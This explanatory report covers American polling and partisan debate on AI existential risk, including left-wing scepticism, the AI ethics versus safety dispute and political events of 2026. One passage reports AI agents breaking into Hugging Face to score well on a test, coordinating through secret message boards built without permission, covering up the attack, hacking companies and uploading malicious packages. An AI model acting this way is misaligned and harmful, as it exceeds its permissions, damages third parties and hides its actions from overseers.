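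Wording also affects how many people appear to believe in the danger. In YouGov's May and June poll, only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim, presented without his name, that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Three times as many people agree when asked whether AI "could someday" be a threat, so it makes no sense to compare Democrats' answers to one question with Republicans' answers to another.

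Harris voters in the Politico poll preferred pausing AI development to continuing it by 30 points (58% to 28%), and Trump voters by only four (44% to 40%). Much of this disagreement may follow from a difference in worry rather than in views about the remedy, since the 14-point gap in support for a pause is only a little larger than the 11-point gap on whether the risk is at least moderate. We can't settle this from Blaze Media's totals, because they don't show how each person answered both questions.

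Support for a halt also depends on the alternatives. Politico found 48% support for a pause when the alternative was to continue. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University offered four options. In that poll, 30% of adults wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Some of the people who backed a pause in Politico's poll, on both sides, would probably have settled for a slowdown.

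The 22-point gap on whether AI is developing too fast is twice the gap on whether the risk is at least moderate. An earlier Fox News poll, covered in the network's *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, also found Democrats more likely than Republicans to say the use of AI was moving too fast. People can be uneasy about AI without minding its speed. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI could make people lazy and cost them personal connections. But she expected progress to be fast, as it is with everything else, and said "the speed doesn't really bother me".

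Conservatives give more weight than liberals to the risk that slowing AI development in the United States might let China move ahead. In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose the careful approach, including majorities of every group, but Republicans and conservatives were more likely than Democrats and liberals to favor rapid development. The Los Angeles Times reports the same difference in the AP-NORC poll, where Republicans were also more likely to say the government should give high priority to economic growth.

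Even so, the race with China is not an overriding concern for most people. In July 2026, 43% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in an April poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter regulation even when told that the country might lose its lead as a result.

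Republicans favor some AI safety measures more than Democrats do because of concern about foreign rivals. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support controls on exporting AI software and hardware (72% to 61%) and national security testing of the most capable models (65% to 56%). Democrats were slightly more likely to support coordinating with other countries (55% to 49%). A conservative who opposes a pause may therefore be quite afraid of powerful AI but think that a Chinese version would be worse.

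Democrats' and Republicans' opinions of AI companies have diverged faster than their opinions of the technology. The Washington Times (2026) covers the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of corporate reputations. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, new to the ranking, had a one-point gap. The newspaper says Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of such companies, a much stronger claim than its figures support. Among Democrats, 35% said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

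Democrats want the government to regulate AI but trust it less than Republicans do. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by The Washington Times, 36% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. Fox News (2026) found in April that 51% of voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. About four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party.

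The table below lists the main results by date. The gap is the Democratic figure minus the Republican one, so a negative gap means Republicans gave the answer more often. The Reuters/Ipsos and Politico rows group people by presidential vote.

| Date | Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, in The Messenger | AI threatens humanity | 60% | 70% | −10 |
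| August 2023 | YouGov | AI could someday threaten the human race's existence | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| April 2025 | Eichen and colleagues | AI will threaten humanity's future | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| April 2025 | Eichen and colleagues | Government should regulate AI strictly | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| June 2025 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Feb–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's effect on the country will be negative | 45% | 38% | 7 |
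| Feb–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| May–June 2026 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Support export controls on AI | 61% | 72% | −11 |
| September 2026 | Politico, in Blaze Media | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| September 2026 | Politico, in Blaze Media | At least a moderate risk that it will | 72% | 61% | 11 |
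| September 2026 | Politico, in Blaze Media | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

### Which dangers track ideology

"Worry about AI" can mean worry about anything from deepfakes to extinction, and liberals and conservatives may have different dangers in mind. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study by the website Clearer Thinking that asked about 16 possible dangers separately. In October 2025, 403 Americans read a short explanation of each danger, in random order, and rated their concern about it from 0 to 4.

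Political views had no detectable effect on people's average concern and were related to only two of the 16 dangers. More conservative people were less worried that AI would increase inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two things have in common, which here is about 5% and under 3%. The researchers compared about a dozen personal traits with the 16 dangers, so one or two weak correlations could easily turn up by chance. The result for inequality is strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The result for bias is less certain, though it fits what conservatives and liberals think about discrimination in general.

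Superintelligence was one of the 14 dangers with no reported link to ideology. People who said they were more spiritual tended to be more concerned about it (0.20), which fits the previous section's hints that religious people are, if anything, more worried. The three dangers that worried people most, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, also had no reported link to politics.

The study reported only correlations stronger than 0.15, so ideology may have had a weaker connection to some of the other dangers. It also left out the environment, which divides the parties more than almost any other danger. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll from September 2026 in which about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. About four in ten Republicans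 were that concerned.

Annenberg's summer survey of 1,320 adults shows the same pattern across several dangers. It asked how AI would affect each area over the next ten years.

| Area | Democrats expecting a negative effect | Republicans expecting a negative effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Education | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| Accuracy of news | 57% | 45% | 12 |
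| Privacy | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |

Democrats were more pessimistic about all six topics, and the gap was largest on the environment and jobs, where they already tend to worry more about what business does. The spring survey found no such gap on medical research, which 57% of each party expected AI to help.

These results conflict less than they seem to with the Clearer Thinking study, which reported no link between ideology and concern about jobs. If two groups of equal size differ by 16 points on a question that splits people roughly in half, the correlation between group and answer is only about 0.16, right around the study's cutoff for reporting a correlation. The nine-point gap on privacy would give a correlation of about 0.1, which is below that cutoff. A party gap that looks large can therefore be a weak predictor of what any particular voter thinks.

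Fear for one's own job is also more common among Democrats. In Annenberg's spring survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. By contrast, in the AP-NORC poll, most people in both parties thought it was important for the government to keep AI under human control. Liberals' extra worry seems to be mostly about familiar liberal causes, and both groups largely share the fear of losing control of AI.

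### How big does a gap have to be?

The AI Policy Institute says that partisan differences on its main safety questions are "negligible". For example, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Whether that five-point gap is meaningful depends on the sampling error.

The institute interviewed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and states a margin of error of 4.2 points. If it had drawn a simple random sample, the margin for a result near 50% would be:

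1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,007) = 3.1 points

The stated margin is larger because of weighting. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample match the population, so a few people can have a large influence on the result. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance, which is the square of the error:

(4.2 ÷ 3.09)² = 1.85

The 1,007 interviews give about as much precision as 544 interviews from a simple random sample. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. Dividing each number by the same ratio, 1.85, gives about 196 and 183 effective respondents. The margin of error for each party is then about seven points on a question that divides the party evenly.

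The margin for the difference between the parties combines the errors of both. It is a little smaller here because opinion on the off switch is lopsided:

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 196 + 0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 183) = 7.1 points

The observed five-point gap is therefore within the margin of error. Among all likely voters, support for an off switch might be anywhere from 12 points higher among Democrats to two points higher among Republicans. The poll shows neither that the parties differ nor that they agree.

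This calculation assumes that the design effect within each party is the same as in the whole sample. AP-NORC Center (2026) publishes separate margins of error for its July poll of 1,165 adults, of 5.4 points for 530 Democrats and 6.0 points for 379 Republicans. These margins imply design effects of about 1.6 and 1.4. If the AI Policy Institute's parties also had a design effect of 1.4, the margin of error on the off switch would shrink to about 6.2 points. Even without weighting it would be 5.2, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption.

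The wording of the question also made a gap hard to find. The institute asked people to agree or disagree that there should be a guaranteed off switch, without mentioning any downside, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. Nearly nine in ten agreed, which left little room for the parties to differ. The institute included counterarguments in many of its other questions, which makes those results more informative. On one of those questions, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, a gap that was also within the margin of error.

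The institute's main comparison of the parties covers 15 measures. The largest gap between them was 11 points, on export controls, with a margin of error of about 9.4 points. That would count as a real difference if it were the only measure, but the largest of 15 gaps is likely to be partly due to chance.

The survey also found that 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. That nine-point gap is just within the margin of error of about ten points, and gender may explain part of it. Women made up 64% of the Democrats in the sample and 47% of the Republicans, and 65% of women were more concerned than excited, compared with 47% of men. If party made no difference to concern among women or among men, this imbalance would still produce a gap of about three points.

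Several of the larger gaps are well above their margins of error. The AP-NORC poll in September found a 22-point gap, and if it had about as many Democrats and Republicans as the July poll, the margin for that gap would be roughly eight points. Annenberg's summer survey also found a 22-point gap, on regulation, and its published design effect of 1.67 gives a margin of about seven points. Politico's 14-point gap on a pause would be outside the margin even with only about 100 effective respondents on each side, and the poll had 2,064 adults in total.

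A margin of error covers only random sampling error. The AI Policy Institute recruited its respondents through online panels that anyone can join, and people who take surveys for rewards may feel differently about technology from other people. Weighting by age, education and past vote corrects for this only if panel members resemble everyone else of the same age, education and vote. The institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers, which is reassuring about its panels in general but doesn't show whether Republicans who join such panels are as relaxed about AI as other Republicans.

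## Why do some on the left dismiss the risk?

Liberal voters now worry about AI more than conservatives do, yet some of the most dismissive writing about AI risk comes from the left. Dan Kagan-Kans tried to explain why in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026. He argues that left-wing intellectuals have decided AI is something to hate, mock and ignore, which leaves the right to shape how society responds to it. His complaint is about AI in general, but it also applies to AI risk, because a writer who thinks chatbots are a trick has no reason to fear that their successors will escape human control.

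As evidence, Kagan-Kans quotes four left-wing publications. A writer in The Nation compared what AI "knows" to what a calculator knows, and others in The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1 described chatbots as machines that predict words or rearrange old text. The novelist Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Kagan-Kans traces the idea to Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. In a 2021 paper, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", which produce plausible sentences without understanding them. Other researchers have cited the paper about 8,000 times.

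Kagan-Kans separates these writers and academics from left-of-centre politicians and their voters. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who ran for Congress on AI regulation, told him that constituents approach him with worries about what AI can do. Kagan-Kans thinks universities are more sceptical partly because researchers who expect rapid progress leave for companies, which have the computing power they need. Peer review also takes so long that published papers often describe outdated systems. As a result, people who trust academics and distrust industry, most of whom are on the left, hear mainly from sceptics.

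That explanation is plausible, but it relies on the impressions of a few people who already take advanced AI seriously. Kagan-Kans also chose his quotations and didn't count how many left-wing writers hold each view. He wasn't the first to make the complaint. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*, a summary of an earlier article in the socialist magazine, says the left mostly "isn't seriously engaging with AI". The left-wing press has become more divided since February. In September, The Nation, one of the four publications he criticised, ran *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which attacks progressives for dismissing the danger.

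### Replies from the left

The technology journalist Brian Merchant replies in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He points out that Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions have often stopped data centres, and that the public cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He gives left-liberal critics much of the credit, though he admits that AI executives helped by promising to automate the world's jobs.

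Kagan-Kans mostly asks whether left-wing intellectuals understand what AI can do, while Merchant mostly asks whether the public shares the left's objections to it. Campaigners can stop a data centre by talking about electricity bills without having any view on superintelligence. Merchant isn't a clear case of denial, since he told the Carnegie Endowment that he wouldn't call AI useless and that it can write code.

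Gita Jackson's reply in Aftermath, *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, is much angrier. Jackson, a leftist who loves gadgets, says every leftist they know is keen on high-speed rail or mRNA vaccines. Leftists ask whether AI improves their lives and livelihoods, and Jackson thinks it has so far done so only for people who stand to get rich from it. This argument is about who benefits, so a person could accept it and still fear superintelligence. But Jackson also defends the autocomplete view, arguing that a simple calculation done billions of times is still only maths.

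Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, mostly agrees with Kagan-Kans. Her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups that campaign for AI regulation in California. She says it doesn't matter politically whether human-level AI is close, because existing systems are already changing society. In her view, the left has gained ground largely because the industry behaves badly. The left talks about corporate power and governance, while people worry about their children, their relationships and what it means to be human. She doesn't think progressives can address those worries after insisting that the technology is unimportant.

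The conservative columnist Ross Douthat, in *The left need sharper AI politics*, sees a contradiction in progressives who call AI useless and also warn that plutocrats will use it to oppress the world. Kagan-Kans makes a similar complaint about jobs. But the two claims are more compatible than these critics suggest. Doctorow argues that managers will fire good workers and replace them with software that can't do the work, and a company can certainly do that. Bad software can do a lot of harm in the hands of powerful people. An AI that took control from everyone, including its owners, would have to be extremely capable, so people on the left who see AI as autocomplete can worry about many of its dangers and still dismiss that one.

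### AI ethics and AI safety

Much of the left's scepticism comes from an older dispute among researchers. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who worried about AI attacked the letter for putting speculative dangers ahead of harms that companies were already causing.

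In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe two camps but warn that the descriptions are stereotypes. AI ethics researchers study bias, inequality, the treatment of workers and environmental damage, and see the causes as mainly social. AI safety researchers worry about extinction, and see the main problem as the technical one of giving a powerful system goals that suit human interests.

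AI ethics researchers say that the AI safety camp consists mostly of highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, who fixate on extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them in any other way. They also accuse it of taking money, students and government attention from more urgent work. Safety researchers reply that their critics dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument and resort to insults. The insults that Bristow and colleagues collected include "fetish", "criti-hype" and "pseudo-religious", so the religion comparison is only one of several ways to call the fear unserious.

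Bristow and colleagues think that one of the main differences between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is how likely they consider uncontrollable AI to be. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers think this is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Other disagreements follow from this, because someone who thinks a danger is imaginary will see money spent on it as wasted and start to wonder about the motives of the people asking for it. Both groups still think technology companies neglect their responsibilities, and they support many of the same regulations.

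### Is the technology overrated?

Bender bases her case on a theory of meaning. Language models learn from text alone, and she argues that a system "cannot in principle" learn what words mean if it never sees the things they refer to. Kagan-Kans points out that no improvement in performance could disprove this. He compares people who repeat it to conservatives who said that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. That is true, but the gas's share of the atmosphere is a poor guide to how much it warms the planet. Likewise, AI could be dangerous even if Bender is right about meaning.

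Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) applies a related argument directly to AI risk. Seymour says a language model has no more of an internal goal than a thermostat does. Talking about a model's "goal" helps researchers predict its behaviour, but in his view the word only describes a regular pattern in the model's output. He thinks the argument for AI risk relies on an unacknowledged switch to a stronger meaning, in which a goal is a real cause that generates further goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources.

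Seymour is right that people use the word loosely. But a heat-seeking missile has no inner life either, and it still reliably flies towards engines. The risk depends on whether AI systems take steps nobody asked for because those steps help them complete a task, and people can check this by watching them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were trying to do well on a test. According to The Nation, independent researchers found that some 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up, using secret message boards they had built without permission. People who argue that AI is a risk predict this kind of intermediate step, whether or not anyone calls it a goal.

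Other evidence from 2026 makes it hard to call the technology fake. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. Researchers say OpenAI's agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a code repository that programmers across the industry use, though OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao worries AI is leading mathematicians to stop sharing their work. AI would be unlikely to have that effect if it couldn't do mathematics, and an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

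Predictions that AI progress was about to stop have also done badly. In autumn 2025, n+1 claimed that AI's improvement was already slowing and would stall. Kagan-Kans notes that three much more capable models came out within weeks. Alexander accuses Steven Pinker of doubting further progress at each new generation of OpenAI's models since 2019. Jackson's test of intelligence, whether a system can count the Rs in "strawberry", is also outdated. Older models often failed it because they process text in chunks of several letters, but that failure was a poor guide to how well they could write code.

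None of this shows that superintelligence is close. The Nation says the Hugging Face agents were persistent and well coordinated, but not superhuman. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, the date Jacob Coxon gave when he resigned from Anthropic. Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, still found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the companies plausible and disconcerting. His position is much easier to defend than the view that AI is just autocomplete, because he doubts the forecast without denying what AI can already do.

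### Are the warnings advertising?

In 2023 Bender wrote that talk of AI doom is itself hype, because "if the 'AI' could take over the world, it must be something amazing". She told the BBC in May 2026 that the companies' warnings fit a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Philip Ball similarly writes in Prospect that AI's boosters and doomers both end up proclaiming its awesome power. Seymour calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it.

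In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, makes the most careful version of the argument that warnings about AI risk work as marketing. AI companies have raised enormous sums, and investors want to believe they are paying for the most powerful technology in history. A technology that could wipe out civilisation, he writes, "can surely handle some work emails". Serazio therefore thinks a warning like Coxon's can be perfectly sincere and still help to sell AI. Seymour also accepts that Coxon means what he says.

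If warnings of doom helped sell AI, we might expect to see them in the companies' advertisements. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the ones he describes seem to promote convenience instead, showing AI organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter and helping with a eulogy. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* adds that Coxon's warning led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. It concludes that the warnings are "a massive failure" if they are marketing for the labs, although they can be good marketing for a whistleblower who wants a book deal.

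In Pew surveys cited by The Nation, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. The warnings evidently didn't scare away all investors, though, since Anthropic went public in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. But AI companies' revenue was also growing very fast, and we can't tell from the offering whether fear of extinction raised the share price.

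If the warnings help to sell AI, that is a reason to check them against evidence from people with no financial stake in AI, but it doesn't show they are false. Industries have often had the opposite motive. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that tobacco and energy companies typically played down the harm their products did.

Critics also reasonably ask why anyone would keep building something they thought might kill everyone. Merchant (2026) put this question to the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor in *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the future of AI at Cambridge, told Kagan-Kans that people new to the subject conclude that the executives either are psychopaths or don't believe what they say. Seymour offers another explanation, that the executives think a careful company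 should build superintelligence before a careless one does.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues in Prospect that governments that write rules for a "future fantasy" will lose sight of who holds power now and neglect the hard work of regulating existing AI. Critics sometimes combine this objection with the comparison to religion. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature, cites a Washington Post article published a week after the editorial, in which critics said claims about AI risk "sound closer to a religion than research" and crowded out other catastrophes.

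Swoboda and colleagues break the objection down into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. These effects then supposedly draw attention away from present harms.

The paper finds little support for most of this. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the alarm about AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. The paper concedes that some trade-offs probably exist. One of its authors works for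 the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so a sceptic might want independent evidence.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that the two University of Zurich political scientists ran between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

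Researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

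The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they wrote them down before collecting data. Even if none were true, about three or four (0.05 × 69) would pass the usual 5% test by luck, so the researchers adjusted their p-values to make the test stricter.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
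|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
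| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. Six of the seven effects on concern about immediate harms were positive, whereas they should have been negative if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. The third experiment didn't reproduce that drop. Its estimate was +0.11 (unadjusted p = 0.45), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40 and so excludes a drop as large as the earlier one. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real.

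In every group, participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Reading about extinction from AI is therefore unlikely to make a liberal who cares about biased hiring software forget that issue, at least in the short term.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, says that the experimental results count against distraction in individuals but leave open the warnings' effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can easily worry about two things at once, but foundations have limited money and parliaments have limited time for hearings. To test for effects on institutions, researchers would have to track grants, hearings and laws over several years and estimate what would have happened without the warnings. Newsom's bills and Biden's order are useful examples,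 but they fall well short of such a test.

### Who is giving the warning?

Some people distrust the warnings because of who issues them. Kat Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". She notes that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. That leaves out most of his experience. Marcus, who disagrees with Coxon about extinction, says Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly at OpenAI, and that people were spreading lies about him.

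The left has good reasons to be suspicious. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer who rejects the autocomplete view, told Kagan-Kans that the tech industry lost credibility by spending the previous decade on cryptocurrencies, which he considers useless for production. Talking Points Memo compares researchers who trade estimates of the chance of extinction to young founders who promise investors fantastic profits, because both put numbers on things they can't measure. Ball complains in Prospect that interviewers treat people from the industry as the only experts, and quotes Bender on the need for "many different kinds of expertise".

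Ball goes further and says that the real answer to the industry's claims is about "the framing", not the probabilities. But the probabilities matter too, because if AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, better framing wouldn't make it any safer. The warnings also don't all come from billionaires. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics and civil society groups signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside the executives.

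Distrust of the messengers can also make people more worried, since those who think AI executives are greedy and reckless have an extra reason to fear what they are building. The Quinnipiac poll showed that many Americans combine distrust with worry, and some politicians on the left do too. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited "the safety of humanity" as one reason for their proposed ban on new data centres, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Even Merchant, who is sure that AI will not exterminate the human race, thinks the fear may help the movement against big technology companies (*The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, 2026).

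### Where the arguments part ways

Koçak and colleagues offer a way to find out which of these disagreements matter most, at least among experts. Their study of Lex Fridman's podcast, which the opening section introduced, covers nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. It worked as follows:

1. Two language models separately broke each guest's statements about AI risk into conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest left unstated. A third model compared the results and settled any differences.
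2. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a value judgement or a definition.
3. They paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, which produced 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions.
4. For those pairs, the models looked for the premises that clashed. They then picked out the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers resolved all the others.

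The researchers compared the root disagreements with the pattern expected if speakers disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This suggests that the extraction was reliable, but not that the models matched and classified the disagreements correctly.

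The optimists' arguments on the podcast resemble the left's doubts about the technology. Ten guests said there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others argued that AI is designed by people and lacks the drives that evolution gave to living things, an argument close to Seymour's point about goals. The study is less informative about the other objections, that a warning is an advertisement or that a billionaire shouldn't be the one giving it, because they aren't forecasts about AI.

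Koçak and colleagues expect evidence to narrow disagreements about forecasts and causes, but think disagreements over definitions need translation or negotiation. A year of new models disproved the forecast in n+1 that AI progress would stall. Bender's claim that language models can't learn meaning depends on how she defines "meaning", so no hack or mathematical proof is likely to change her mind.

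## Is AI risk becoming a partisan issue?

The two parties haven't yet divided over AI risk, but they divided over environmental protection in the 1990s after both had supported it for years. Most voters will hear about superintelligence from politicians they already like or dislike, and few will ever weigh a theory of meaning against a forecast of AI progress. In September 2026, a famous senator, the president and the vice president all took public positions on AI risk within three weeks.

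### How party lines form

An issue usually becomes partisan when prominent politicians take opposite sides and their supporters follow them. Campaign groups and donors move towards the party that welcomes them. Politicians then risk losing money and endorsements if they disagree with their own party, so fewer do.

People who know little about an issue may miss these signals. Two polls in swing states in 2011 found that Democrats and Republicans who said they knew little about climate change held similar views on it. Greater knowledge went with more concern among Democrats and less among Republicans. Knowledge of the science alone should have moved both groups the same way, so better-informed people had probably also learned which side their party was on.

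### The record before September 2026

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's budget bill. Senators were less united than the tally suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. He and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, later pushed for similar language in the annual defence bill, but by December Congress had rejected the idea a second time, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Trump then signed an executive order to limit state AI rules, Gizmodo reports.

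Axios called Republicans "the AI party" because Trump's views are in practice the party's. His officials had scorned AI safety from the start. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes a speech in which Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, complained of a "doomer industrial complex".

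The Trump administration acted more cautiously on AI in 2026. Anthropic had withheld Mythos, a model that could find security flaws extraordinarily quickly, and by May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump issued an executive order on AI security on 2 June and a national security memorandum four days later. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the two directives as more custodial than the previous approach, which had given companies a free hand. Republicans who looked to Trump for guidance that summer would have seen him both deregulating AI and taking precautions against it.

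The administration was already hostile to effective altruism. Months before September, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) accused the company of hiding behind the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and mocked its "defective altruism". The Effective Altruism Forum post *Department of War* reproduces the statement. The dispute was about who controls a military supplier's software and had little to do with extinction.

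On the left, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill on 25 March to halt new data centres. Sanders's office presented it in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* as a pause to ensure the safety of humanity. But the halt would last until Congress passed laws that also dealt with electricity prices, climate change, lost jobs and the sharing of AI's profits. Combining the causes gives people who care about any one of them a reason to support the bill, and it also gives conservatives reason to see worry about AI as part of the progressive agenda.

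### What happened in September

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a forthcoming bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 11 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes an essay calling for slower development |
| 13 September | Trump, in Ireland, calls people who want to slow AI a negative force |
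| 14 September | Trump writes that the idea of AI destroying humanity is a hoax |
| By 16 September | Vance tells AI companies to stop if they are "building Frankenstein" |
| 22 September | Trump tells the United Nations that he will encourage superintelligence |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill |

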